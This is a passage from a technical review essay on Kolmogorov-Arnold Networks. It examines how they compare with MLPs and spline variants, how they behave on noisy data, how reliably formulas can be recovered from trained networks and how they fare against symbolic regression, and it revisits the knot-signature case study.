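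Li admits that MNIST is not the best case for KANs and that the test shows only that the two versions are equivalent. One image dataset is weak evidence about precise fitting, where the choice of bump might matter more. Splines, unlike finite sums of Gaussians, can reproduce a straight line exactly. Li's conclusion that KANs "are indeed RBF networks with fixed centers" needs a qualification. A classical radial basis function (RBF) network measures the distance from the whole input vector to each centre, so its bumps can respond to combinations of inputs. FastKAN applies its Gaussians to one input at a time, so a single layer is still an additive model.

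### Giving an MLP learned splines

Yu and colleagues made the opposite change, keeping the MLP and replacing its fixed nonlinearity with a learned B-spline. In one of their versions, each node adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through its own curve $s_j$:

$$y_j = s_j\Big(\sum_i w_{j,i}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

Putting curves on the nodes takes far fewer parameters than putting one on every edge. In a layer with 20 inputs, 20 outputs and 11 parameters per curve, curves on the edges need 4,400 parameters, while curves on the nodes need 620 (220 for the curves and 400 for the weights).

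KANs had beaten ordinary MLPs with the same number of parameters on seven of eight formulas from the original KAN paper. Yu and colleagues then tested MLPs with spline activations and hidden layers of 10 or 20 nodes, keeping the other settings the same. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on all eight.

Yu and colleagues ran a more detailed comparison on two image datasets and on the two tabular datasets where the MLP had not outperformed the KAN. With splines, the MLPs performed comparably to the KANs on both tabular datasets, but on images they improved little and needed more computation. It made no significant difference whether the spline came before or after the linear map, or whether there was one curve for every pair of input and output or only one per input or per output.

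*Bridging KAN and MLP* (2025), which introduces a hybrid of the two designs, interprets these results as a sign that the activation function, not the architecture, is the critical factor. I think this is mostly right for accuracy on formulas, though the evidence is more limited than it sounds.

Yu and colleagues compared the positions of the curves only on images and tables, so they did not test whether a curve per edge helps on formulas when everything else is equal. The spline MLPs were also two to four times as wide as the KANs they matched.

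### PowerMLP

Qiu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *PowerMLP*, removed the learned curves altogether. Like the translation of KANs into MLPs, their design rests on writing a spline as a sum of ReLU powers. The simplest bump, a triangle that rises from 0 to a peak at 1 and returns to zero at 2, is

$$\max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-1) + \max(0,x-2)$$

A cubic bump needs five such terms, each cubed. The formula needs no recursion. A PowerMLP layer therefore applies a cubed ReLU to the usual weighted sums and adds a weighted SiLU of each input:

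$$\mathbf{y} = \alpha\,\text{SiLU}(\mathbf{x}) + \max(0,\,\omega\mathbf{x}+\gamma)^3$$

Each connection carries two numbers, one in $\alpha$ and one in $\omega$, and nothing in the nonlinearity changes during training. The last layer is purely linear. Qiu and colleagues compared three very small networks:

| Network | Shape | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN, $G=3$, $k=3$ | [2, 1, 1] | 24 | 564 |
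| MLP with ReLU | [2, 6, 1] | 25 | 36 |
| PowerMLP, cubed ReLU | [2, 4, 1] | 25 | 40 |

The FLOPs formula in the same paper gives about 612 for this KAN, not 564, but either figure is at least 14 times the PowerMLP's. Sharing bumps between edges narrows the gap in wide layers but would not help here, because each node feeds only one edge. On eight tasks, the PowerMLP's measured training times were 24 to 95 times shorter than the KAN's and close to the MLP's.

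To compare accuracy, Qiu and colleagues trained networks of about 25 and about 700 parameters on the special functions from the KAN paper. Of the 15 functions in their table, PowerMLP had the lowest error on 11 at the small size and 10 at the large size. KANs had the lowest error on two at the small size and five at the large size. PowerMLP also did better than both KANs and the plain MLP on two tabular and two text datasets, but the plain MLP did better on images.

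The KANs in this test had a fixed shape, [2, 1, 1] or [2, 2, 1, 1]. The smaller one is an additive model with one extra curve, so it cannot represent most of these functions at any grid size. Liu and colleagues had searched over shapes, and for the associated Legendre function with $m=0$ they found a [2, 2, 1] KAN with an error of $5.25\times10^{-5}$. On that function, the larger fixed-shape KAN had an error of $1.88\times10^{-3}$ and PowerMLP $6.72\times10^{-3}$. PowerMLP beat KANs whose shapes had not been chosen to suit each function, which is a weaker result than beating the best KAN a search could find.

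Qiu and colleagues also ablated their own design on the function $x\exp(-y)$. Replacing the cubed ReLU with an ordinary one increased the error at every size they tried. Removing the SiLU term often made no difference to the accuracy of shallow networks, but deep ones failed to converge without it. The second result may also be relevant to KANs, since every KAN edge has a similar SiLU term.

The two kinds of network can represent the same splines, but that does not make them equally easy to train. *InKAN* (2026) cites Carl de Boor's result that the truncated powers are poorly conditioned. Two cubed ReLUs with nearby thresholds are almost the same function, so a fit has to balance large coefficients of opposite sign, and small errors in them matter. B-spline bumps mostly avoid this problem because they overlap only with their neighbours. *InKAN* uses the truncated powers to calculate the bumps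 quickly but keeps the bumps as the basis.

### Noisy targets

All the formula tests so far used exact data. Shen, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Functions with Noise*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 3,000 training targets and measured the error again. The last column of the table gives the error that least-squares theory predicts, $0.2\sqrt{p/3000}$, for a model with $p$ free coefficients, counting eight per edge.

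| Function | Shape | RMSE, clean data | RMSE, noisy data | Predicted from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ | [2, 5, 1] | 0.0055 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| $xy$ | [2, 5, 1] | 0.0013 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Exponential of two sines, four inputs | [4, 2, 1, 1] | 0.0042 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The error rose between 6- and 24-fold, and Shen and colleagues conclude that noise seriously reduces the effectiveness of KANs. They attribute this to the smoothness of the edge functions, which cannot follow jagged data. But a model that cannot follow the noise should recover the true function better. The last column suggests instead that the KANs did about as well as any model with roughly 100 free coefficients would. If so, the error should be inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, as Shen and colleagues found. The study did not include an MLP, so it cannot show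 that KANs are more vulnerable to noise than MLPs.

By this calculation, refining the grid to 50 intervals would make the noise part of the error about 2.6 times as large, because each curve would have 53 coefficients instead of eight. Grid refinement gave KANs their most impressive accuracy, but on noisy data it can make them less accurate.

The compact [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN, whose shape matches the formula for the four-input function, also gave erratic results as Shen and colleagues added data, and sometimes did worse with more. A [4, 4, 2, 1] KAN, with 26 curves instead of 11, was steadier and more accurate. The more accurate network was therefore harder to read, even though the researchers knew a smaller shape that matched the formula.

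The same group (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) then added an MLP to the comparison in *KAN versus MLP on Irregular or Noisy Functions*. They fitted functions of one variable with matched parameter counts, for example 120 for a [1, 5, 1] KAN and 118 for a [1, 39, 1] MLP. On clean data, KANs did better on smooth functions, on functions that shoot up near a point, and on functions that oscillate faster and faster. MLPs did better on functions with a kink, such as $|x|$, or a jump. This would be expected if the type of nonlinearity determines which network does better, since a cubic spline is smooth at its breakpoints and has to round off a corner. With noise added, the KAN had lower error than the MLP on smooth functions when noise was low and higher error when noise was high, while noise obscured the kinks and jumps for both networks.

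Later papers disagree about how well KANs tolerate noise partly because they measure different things. In *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026), 10% noise raised a KAN's mean squared error by 4% and an MLP's 15-fold, which the paper presents as evidence of the KAN's robustness. But the MLP was more accurate at every noise level. Its error rose from 0.002 to 0.024, while the KAN's rose from 0.075 to 0.078.

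*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks as Implicit Regularizers* (2026), a study of star classification, comes closer to swapping a single component. It attributes the KAN's resistance to noise to regularisation, meaning anything that discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in the data, such as smooth splines and a penalty on large coefficients. An MLP with its own regularisation slightly outperformed the KAN in some tests, and the paper concludes that existing MLP pipelines do not need a KAN for this purpose. On images, *Can KAN Work?* (2024) reports that wrong labels hurt networks with KAN layers more than they hurt a plain convolutional network, the usual design for images.

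Noise can also make a KAN unreadable. *KAN/MultKAN with Physics-Informed Spline fitting (KAN-PISF) for ordinary/partial differential equation discovery* (2024) tries to recover the equation of a vibrating system from measurements. With clean data and a sparsity penalty, the trained KAN had few active edges and gave the equation. With 10% noise and the same penalty, many edges stayed active. A stronger penalty reduced their number, but the paper warns that an equation found this way is probably wrong and recommends removing the noise first.

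### Whether a spline MLP is a KAN under another name

Defenders of KANs can reply to Yu and colleagues that an MLP with learned splines has adopted the KAN idea, so its success counts in favor of KANs. The original paper by Liu and colleagues gives this reply some support, because it describes KANs as "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs", and an MLP with learned splines is another such combination.

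Other supporters define a KAN differently. *ABFR-KAN* (2026), on brain scan analysis, insists that KANs are not simply MLPs with learnable activation functions, because a KAN replaces every weight with a function on an edge. The two definitions are hard to hold at once. If learned curves define a KAN, the swaps confirm that its defining feature works on formulas, but if the definition requires a curve on every edge, they suggest that the accuracy came from something else.

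If the first position is right, the accuracy claim still holds in a narrower form, which is that networks with spline-like nonlinearities fit smooth functions of few inputs better per parameter than networks with a plain ReLU do. PowerMLP also weakens the claim that learning the curves helps, because its nonlinearity is fixed, although its units can add up to a spline. Yu and colleagues did not try their swap on differential equations, where KANs had their largest lead at equal parameter counts, so the accuracy claim might hold more strongly there.

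Readability depends much more on where the curves are. In the first layer of a KAN, the horizontal axis of every curve is a measured quantity, such as temperature. If a spline MLP mixes its inputs first, each axis is a weighted sum of all the inputs. This can be harmless with two inputs. Such a network can multiply $x$ and $y$ with only two curves, using $xy = (x+y)^2/4 - (x-y)^2/4$, which is easier to follow than a KAN's six. With ten inputs, though, each axis would combine ten quantities.

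A version with one curve per input, applied before the linear map, avoids the blending:

$$y_j = \sum_i w_{j,i}\,s_i(x_i)$$

A layer that learns one curve per input and then applies a weight matrix is a KAN layer in which all the edges leaving a node share one curve, up to scale. With ten inputs and 20 outputs, it has ten curves and 200 weights, where a full KAN layer has 200 curves. This restriction rules out the identity that Liu and colleagues' trained KAN found, $2xy = (x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)$, which needs both $x$ and $x^2$ from the same node, but it still allows the network they built by hand to multiply. Yu and colleagues found that one curve per input did about as well as one per edge on their four datasets, but they measured only accuracy and did not examine the curves.

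Speeding up a KAN can also make it less readable. Liu and colleagues encourage sparsity by penalising the size of each edge function's output over the data. EfficientKAN penalises the spline coefficients instead, as *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* explains. Each FastKAN edge still has a curve that can be plotted. PowerMLP has only weights and thresholds, so a user who switches to it for speed loses the curves that made a small KAN readable.

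## Tests of formula recovery where the answer is known

The curves on a KAN's edges can be plotted, but they still have to be converted into a formula. To find out how often this works, researchers generate data from a known formula, train a KAN on the data and check whether they recover the formula.

### From a trained network to a formula

Liu and colleagues start with a network that is larger than necessary and shrink it. They define the size of an edge function as its average absolute output over the $N_p$ training inputs:

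$$|\phi|_1 = \frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{s=1}^{N_p}\big|\phi(x^{(s)})\big|$$

The size of a layer, $|\Phi|_1$, is the sum of the sizes of its edges. During training they add a penalty to the prediction error, with a strength $\lambda$ that the user sets:

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\sum_l\Big(|\Phi_l|_1 + S(\Phi_l)\Big), \qquad S(\Phi) = -\sum_{i,j}\frac{|\phi_{i,j}|_1}{|\Phi|_1}\log\frac{|\phi_{i,j}|_1}{|\Phi|_1}$$

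The second term, $S$, is the layer's entropy. It is high when many edges have similar sizes and zero when only one edge has nonzero size. Liu and colleagues found that penalising size alone did not make KANs sparse enough, perhaps for two reasons. First, two edges of size 0.5 have the same total size as one of 0.9 and one of 0.1, although the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. Second, training can shrink all the outputs of a middle layer tenfold and stretch the next layer's curves to compensate, which lowers the total size without removing any edges. This leaves the entropy unchanged, because entropy depends only on the ratios between sizes.

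The program then prunes whole nodes. It keeps a middle node only if the node's largest incoming edge and largest outgoing edge both exceed a threshold size, 0.01 by default. Because the threshold is an absolute number, the result can depend on the units. If a network predicts heights in metres and a node's largest outgoing edge has size 5, the same edge has size 0.005 when the heights are in kilometres, and the program deletes the node. Users can avoid this by rescaling their data first.

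Next comes symbolification. For a candidate function $f$, such as a sine, the program collects the values $x$ entering an edge and the values $y$ leaving it, and looks for four constants that make

$$y \approx c\,f(ax+b)+d$$

The fitting procedure searches over a grid of values for $a$ and $b$, and finds the best $c$ and $d$ for each pair by linear regression. The constants are necessary because training need not produce a plain sine. In a network for $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, the two inner edges might carry $0.7\sin(\pi x)+0.2$ and $0.7y^2-0.1$, and the outer edge $\exp((s-0.1)/0.7)$, where $s$ is their sum. The shifts and scales cancel, so the output is exact.

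Once every edge has a named function, the user continues training only the constants, and a computer algebra program combines the functions into one expression.

### Where a person has to guess

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, starting from a [2, 5, 1] KAN with 15 edges.

| Step | Result in the example | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Train with the penalty | Four of the five middle nodes fade | The starting shape and the penalty strength $\lambda$ |
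| Prune | The shape becomes [2, 1, 1], with three edges | Whether the default threshold is suitable |
| Name the curves | A sine, a square and an exponential | The name of each curve, by eye or from a list of suggestions |
| Retrain the constants | The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision | Whether the remaining error is small enough |
| Print the formula | $1.0e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}$ | Whether 3.14 means $\pi$ |

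Naming the curves is the hardest decision. Liu and colleagues assume that the user can recognise the functions from the plots, and they provide a program that suggests candidates for users who cannot. Success is also unusually easy to recognise in this example because the data contain no noise, so the correct formula reduces the error almost to zero. With noisy measurements the error never gets that low, and the correct formula can be hard to tell from a slightly wrong one.

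"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" reports similar success on other functions whose structure was known. For the distance formula $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$, pruning reduced a [4, 3, 3, 1] KAN to [4, 2, 1, 1], whose layers follow the order in which a person would calculate it. For $\tanh(5(x_1^4+x_2^4+x_3^4-1))$, a stand-in for a physical phase transition, the fourth powers and the tanh appeared on the edges.

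The result of one test by Liu and colleagues depended on the random seed. They built a dataset of six variables with two hidden relations, $x_3=\exp(\sin x_1+x_2^2)$ and $x_5=x_4^3$, and trained a KAN to tell real rows from shuffled ones. With one seed the network showed the relation among the first three variables, and with another it showed the one between $x_4$ and $x_5$, so a single run would have found only half of the structure. They say they would like a more systematic method for finding all the relations.

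### Several correct decompositions

A KAN can fit a formula perfectly without containing the curves a reader expects. For example, Liu and colleagues' two multiplication networks are built on $(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)$ and $(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2$. If the inputs are positive, $\exp(\log x+\log y)$ gives the same product with only one middle node. All three have zero error, so which one training finds depends on the shape of the network, the penalty and the random start.

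In principle this does no harm, since all three expressions simplify to $xy$ if their constants are exact. But if training ends with $0.50(x+y)^2-0.49x^2-0.50y^2$, the result simplifies to $xy+0.01x^2$, and the reader has to decide whether the small extra term is real. A reader who looks only at the curves could also wrongly conclude that squares matter in the problem.

Trigonometric identities cause the same problem. A standard test function, $2\sin x\cos y$, equals $\sin(x+y)+\sin(x-y)$, so a KAN can represent it without a cosine or a product.

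Liu and colleagues print the velocity-addition formula $\tanh(\text{artanh}\,u+\text{artanh}\,v)$ with arctan in place of artanh. For $u=v=0.5$ the correct formula gives 0.8 and the printed one gives 0.73. Arctan and artanh are hard to tell apart in a plot of slow velocities, since they differ by only about 6% at 0.3.

### Multiplication nodes

Multiplication is awkward for ordinary KANs, so *KAN 2.0* (Ziming Liu and four co-authors, 2024) introduced a variant called MultKAN. A MultKAN layer begins as an ordinary KAN layer, in which curves feed into sums. Some of these sums pass unchanged through addition nodes to the next layer, while others go through multiplication nodes, each of which multiplies $k$ sums together. Without multiplication nodes, a MultKAN is an ordinary KAN.

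To multiply $x$ and $y$, a MultKAN needs three curves, all straight lines. Two bring in $x$ and $y$, and the third carries the product to the output. An ordinary KAN of shape [2, 2, 1] has six curves, some of them parabolas. *KAN/MultKAN with Physics-Informed Spline fitting (KAN-PISF) for ordinary/partial differential equation discovery* gives an example in which one multiplication node and three curves reveal the exact relationship without further algebra. *SINDy-KANs* (2026), which uses KANs to find equations of motion, also describes networks with multiplication nodes as simpler and easier to interpret than sums of squares.

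The user now has to choose the number of multiplication nodes as well as addition nodes. Products also bring an ambiguity of their own. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a network to compute $\sin(x)/x$ for $x$ between 1 and 15. It had one multiplication node, fed by two curves that both took $x$ as input, so the natural solution was $\sin x$ on one edge and $1/x$ on the other. An ordinary spline KAN fitted the data accurately, but neither of its curves resembled a simple function. The reason is that for any function $g$ that is never zero,

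$$\frac{\sin x}{x} = \big[g(x)\sin x\big]\cdot\Big[\frac{1}{x\,g(x)}\Big]$$

Every choice of $g$ gives the same output, and nothing in the prediction error favours $g=1$.

### Giving a curve the wrong name

Even a curve with a simple shape can receive the wrong name, because the four constants make each candidate very flexible. Take the curve $x^2$ between −1 and 1. The expression

$$\frac{2}{0.3^2}\big(1-\cos(0.3x)\big)$$

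differs from it by less than 0.008 anywhere in that range, and it has the form $c\sin(ax+b)+d$. A smaller frequency brings it closer still. A spline trained on real data will usually differ from a perfect parabola by more than this, so a program that picks the best fit may choose the sine. Predictions within the range hardly change, but at $x=10$ the sine version gives 44 and the parabola 100.

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested how much this matters. They trained a MultKAN with one hidden layer on up to 2,000 examples of each of ten formulas from the Feynman set. They then converted the network to a formula in the standard way, choosing the best-fitting function from a library of 25 for each edge separately. They varied the network's width, the strength of the penalty, the number of pruning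 rounds and the random seed, one at a time.

Their alternative tests each candidate function inside the network. The program takes the most important edge that is still a spline, replaces it with a candidate function, trains the whole network for 100 steps and records the error. It then restores the network and tries the next candidate, keeping the one with the lowest error. The table gives the median squared error of the final formulas on test data, across the settings for width, penalty and pruning.

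| Formula | Standard naming | Best alternative | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction (I.12.1) | 9.49 | 0.0212 | 99.8% |
| Kinetic energy (I.13.4) | 69.4 | 0.643 | 99.1% |
| Gravitational force (I.9.18) | 0.0992 | 0.000248 | 99.8% |
| Dipole field (II.6.15a) | 0.00258 | 0.00223 | 13.6% |

The friction law is the product of the coefficient of friction and the force pressing the surfaces together. The network had two multiplication nodes, so three straight lines would have represented the law exactly. The standard procedure still produced formulas with a typical error of about 3.

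For kinetic energy, the standard procedure's squared error averaged 1,310 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210. One run with a very large error and two with much smaller ones would produce figures like these. The new procedure, applied to the same kind of network, averaged 0.735, with a standard deviation of 0.394.

Naming edges inside the network gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas. On the other three, including the dipole field, standard naming applied to a network with Gaussian bumps instead of splines gave the lowest median error. The choice of curve can therefore matter as much as the naming procedure.

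Sovrano and colleagues probably made the standard procedure perform worse by limiting each stage of training to 200 steps and switching off the software's optional preference for simpler functions. They switched it off because people assign the simplicity scores by hand, and such a score can decide a near-tie for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Their tables give prediction errors, not the number of correct formulas, so they do not show how often the better procedure recovers the law itself. That procedure also takes a lot of computation, since training 25 candidates for 100 steps each adds up to 2,500 steps per edge.

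### Putting formulas into the training

Bagrow and Bongard avoid the separate naming step. In their network, S2KAN, each edge function is a sum of named functions, sine and cosine terms, and a spline, and each item has a gate $z$ that switches it on or off:

$$\phi(x) = \sum_m z_m c_m\,\psi_m(x) + z_{\text{sp}}\,\phi_{\text{spline}}(x)$$

During training the gates take random values between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts the probability that each one is open. Afterwards every gate is either open or closed. The quantity to minimise combines the error with a price for open gates:

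$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\log(\text{MSE}) + \beta\,\frac{k\log n}{2n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $k$ is the expected number of parameters behind open gates. A named function counts as one parameter and a spline, in the paper's settings, as 15. With 800 examples and $\beta=1$, the benefit of a named function outweighs its penalty if it lowers the mean squared error by about 0.8%, while a spline must lower it by about 12%. The network can therefore still use a spline where no named function fits well enough.

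Bagrow and Bongard compared S2KAN with an ordinary KAN by measuring symbolic fidelity, their term for the share of active edges whose curve a short sum of simple functions can reproduce within a set tolerance. They used the Nguyen benchmark, a standard set of formulas for symbolic regression, and ran each network from ten random starts.

For the ordinary KAN, the result depended heavily on the network's shape. The formula $x^3+x^2+x$ has one input, so a single curve is enough. With that shape, the KAN's error was $5.4\times10^{-6}$, and two simple terms reproduced its curve to within 1%. With an unnecessary hidden layer of three nodes, the error was 100 times larger, and in the typical run two terms could not reproduce any of the curves that closely. Here the network that was easier to read was also more accurate, as in Liu and colleagues' example with a [2, 1, 1] KAN.

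S2KAN was more readable than the ordinary KAN but less accurate. With a hidden layer of three nodes, two simple terms were enough to describe all of S2KAN's active edges but only 17% of the ordinary KAN's (medians over the ten formulas). S2KAN's median error was about 15 times larger, though still small. Across all the formulas and shapes, the ordinary KAN had an error below 1% of the target's spread in 29 of 30 cases, and S2KAN did in 23. For $\sin(x^2)\cos x-1$, the network with an added multiplication node explained only 80% of the variation in the typical run and 27% or less in the worst quarter of runs.

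Bagrow and Bongard also trained both networks on measured data, where nobody knows the right formula. The table gives medians over 30 runs. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in new data that the network predicts.

| Data | Edges at the start | Active edges after training | Named functions only | Named functions, sines and cosines | $R^2$, S2KAN | $R^2$, KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an aerofoil | 30 | 26 | 6 | 23 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
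| Strength of concrete | 448 | 61 | 25 | 61 | 0.894 | 0.915 |
| Output of a power plant | 25 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 0.937 | 0.932 |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 30 | 16 | 6 | 14 | 0.682 | 0.696 |

On the aerofoil data, 6 of the 26 active edges are pure formulas if only library functions such as powers, logarithms and exponentials count, and 23 are if sines and cosines also count. I would not count them here, because a few sines and cosines can approximate almost any smooth curve over a limited range, much as a spline does. In one of the models of concrete strength, the main curve for age is a straight line plus two such terms, and Bagrow and Bongard point out that this does not mean strength rises and falls periodically.

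The complete formula would also be long. The typical aerofoil network has about 64 open terms outside its splines, many of them nested inside other functions. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that even if every edge has a simple expression, the overall formula can be cumbersome. Their measure also favours S2KAN somewhat, because they test the curves against functions that S2KAN could choose from during training.

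Even so, these results are some of the better evidence for the claim that one network can be both accurate and readable. S2KAN was slightly more accurate than the ordinary KAN on two datasets and slightly less accurate on the other two, with far fewer parameters on all four. The gain in readability came from changing the training objective and the edge functions, so it does not show that the original KANs were readable.

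### KANs against symbolic regression

Symbolic regression programs search directly for a formula that fits the data, without first training a network. Liu and colleagues agree that such a program would be a reasonable choice for $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, but they give several reasons to prefer a KAN. They call symbolic regression brittle and hard to debug, because it either succeeds or fails and gives no useful intermediate results. A KAN searches continuously by gradient descent, which they expect to be more robust, and a user can inspect and change it. A KAN can also numerically approximate a target that has no formula in the program's vocabulary.

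Their last argument holds up best, as the Bessel function example showed. S2KAN can also fall back on splines. When Bagrow and Bongard removed $1/x$ from its library and retrained it on $\sin(x)/x$, a spline learned the missing function almost exactly in three of five runs.

The argument about robustness applies only to the first half of the procedure, gradient descent, which is continuous. Deleting a node or matching a curve to a known function is a discrete choice, and the results of Sovrano and colleagues show how much these choices can vary between runs. Some symbolic regression programs also give results between full success and failure. PySR, for example, evolves a population of candidate formulas and returns the best one it has found at each level of complexity.

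Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025) make the most direct comparison in *KAN-SR*. They used a version of the Feynman formulas whose inputs cover realistic ranges, often many orders of magnitude, and counted how often their program found the true equation. Of the eight rival programs, PySR was best or tied for best on the basic problems. They also tested the programs on data with irrelevant inputs added.

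| Problems | PySR | KAN-SR | PySR, irrelevant inputs | KAN-SR, irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 60% | 93.3% | 20% | 86.7% |
| 40 medium | 30% | 60% | 5% | 55% |
| 50 hard | 4% | 12% | 0% | 10% |

KAN-SR solved 58 of the 120 basic problems and PySR solved 32. With irrelevant inputs, they solved 53 and 8. Noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the typical target value reduced KAN-SR's total to 28. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez did not test the other programs with noise, and they took those programs' scores from an earlier benchmark paper instead of rerunning them.

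These margins are large, but KAN-SR combines KANs with several other methods. It can begin with a brute-force search through simple products and quotients, which would find the friction law before any KAN was trained. It then uses techniques from AI Feynman, an earlier symbolic regression program, to test whether the problem splits into smaller ones, for instance because the target depends only on the difference between two inputs. It also tries transformations of the output, such as its logarithm. The published scores are for the whole pipeline, so they don't show how much the KANs contributed.

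The KANs in these tests had only one layer, in which each unit adds or multiplies functions of the separate inputs. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez left out the stage with deeper networks to avoid solutions that are harder to interpret, and they say that large, deep KANs become "diffuse" and hinder the extraction of formulas. The best recovery results for KANs thus come from a design close to an additive model. Researchers also make some of the decisions in advance. In one of the two methods for naming curves, the program multiplies each candidate's error by $5^{\Theta}$, where $\Theta$ is a complexity score that they set by hand, so a function that scores one point higher wins only if its error is less than one fifth as large.

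A good fit did not guarantee the right law either. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez simulated a fermentation tank and tried to recover the equation for the growth of the microbes, with $X$ for their concentration and $S$ for the concentration of sugar:

$$\text{true: } \frac{30.87\,XS}{(X+121.87)(S+105.4)} \qquad \text{recovered: } \frac{0.25\,XS}{S+103.51}$$

The recovered equation predicted new runs closely but lacked the factor $X+121.87$, which describes how crowding slows growth. The data contained little information about this factor because the amount of sugar in the tank kept $X$ from rising much above 6.7. The factor therefore changed by only about 5% over a run, and the researchers had added 2% noise to the measurements. Any symbolic regression method would struggle here, but a user who trusted the recovered formula would mispredict growth in a denser tank.

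A comparison on particle masses shows how hard it is to judge whether a program has recovered a formula. *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) used the masses of a family of eight particles that includes the proton and the neutron. The textbook formula gives the mass from two properties, isospin $I$ and hypercharge $Y$:

$$M = a + bY + c\Big[I(I+1)-\tfrac14Y^2\Big]$$

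PySR produced $80.0\,I^2-189.5\,Y+1111.5$ instead of the textbook formula, and the paper counts this as a failure. But the eight particles have only four different combinations of $I$ and $Y$.

| Particles | $I$ | $Y$ | $I(I+1)-\frac14Y^2$ | $I^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proton, neutron | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Lambda | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigma | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Xi | 1/2 | −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The last column is exactly half of the one before it, so PySR's expression equals the textbook formula with $c=40$ for these particles. The two formulas differ for other families of particles, so choosing between them requires data or theory beyond these masses.

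The KAN's expression had an error of 1.10 MeV (a unit of particle mass), compared with 3.18 MeV for PySR's. The textbook formula's error on the four average masses is at least about 3.2 MeV, whatever values its three constants take. If both errors refer to the same masses, the KAN's expression fits better because it contains something the textbook formula lacks.

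## Case studies in knot theory and condensed-matter physics

Liu and colleagues also tried KANs on two research problems, one about knots and one about electrons in disordered materials, and offered the results as evidence that KANs can help scientists discover laws. Other researchers had already solved both problems, so readers can compare each KAN's answer with the accepted one and see how much of the KAN's answer a person supplied.

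### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however you bend or stretch the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from algebra, such as the signature, which is always an even number. Others come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural curved geometry with its own volume and lengths. Few results connect the algebraic invariants to the geometric ones.

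In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney used a neural network to look for a connection between the geometric invariants of knots and their signatures. They generated about 2.7 million knots and trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 nodes to predict each knot's signature from its invariants. The MLP was right for 78% of the test knots, compared with about 25% for guessing, and its wrong answers were all off by 2, the smallest possible error.

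They then calculated how strongly the MLP's error responded to a small change in each input. Three inputs stood out, and a network trained on those three alone did as well as the original. All three describe the cusp, the region close to the knot. One can unroll the boundary of this region into a parallelogram. One side is a length $\lambda$, and the other is a complex number $\mu$ with a real part $\mu_r$ and an imaginary part $\mu_i$. The mathematicians on the team combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

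$$\text{slope} = \text{Re}\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\Big) = \frac{\lambda\,\mu_r}{\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2}$$

The slope is roughly twice the signature. If $\lambda=20$ and $\mu=1+2i$, the slope is 4 and the signature should be about 2. A straight line fitted to the slope alone also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so the slope captured everything the MLP had extracted from the geometry.

The team first conjectured that the volume of the space around the knot limits the gap between the slope and twice the signature. They then built about 36,000 unusual knots to test this and found counterexamples. In *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), they proved a corrected version, in which the gap is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of the injectivity radius, a measure of how tight the space is at its narrowest.

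The MLP played a small part in this. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, pointed out that the team used machine learning only to establish that the signature was predictable and to find which inputs mattered. He thought conventional statistics would probably have been enough, since only three of about a dozen inputs were relevant. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) likewise credits the mathematicians with the new concept, the conjecture and the proof.

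### Two hundred parameters against three hundred thousand

Liu and colleagues trained a KAN of shape [17, 1, 14] on the same task, with 17 invariants as inputs and one output for each of 14 possible signatures. Its test accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 78.0% for DeepMind's MLP. They reported that the KAN had about 200 parameters and the MLP about 300,000, and called it remarkable that KANs could be both more accurate and much more parameter-efficient.

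Both parameter counts are imprecise. The KAN has 186 spline coefficients, six for each of its 31 curves, but Yu and colleagues' formula, which also counts scale factors and other constants, gives nearly 300. DeepMind's MLP has 190,214 parameters.

Within days, SHI-Labs, a group at Georgia Tech, published a correction in its code release *CompactNet* (2024), writing that the KAN paper's comparison "had some errors". The group kept DeepMind's code almost unchanged and mainly varied the size of the network. The last column of the table gives the accuracy after retraining on only the few invariants that mattered most.

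| Network | Parameters | Accuracy, all 17 invariants | Accuracy, selected invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's MLP, as published | 190,214 | 78% | 78% |
| DeepMind's MLP, retrained by SHI-Labs | 190,214 | 81.38% | 80.14% |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 50 | 4,164 | 87.15% | 82.65% |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 5 | 204 | 82.19% | 81.33% |
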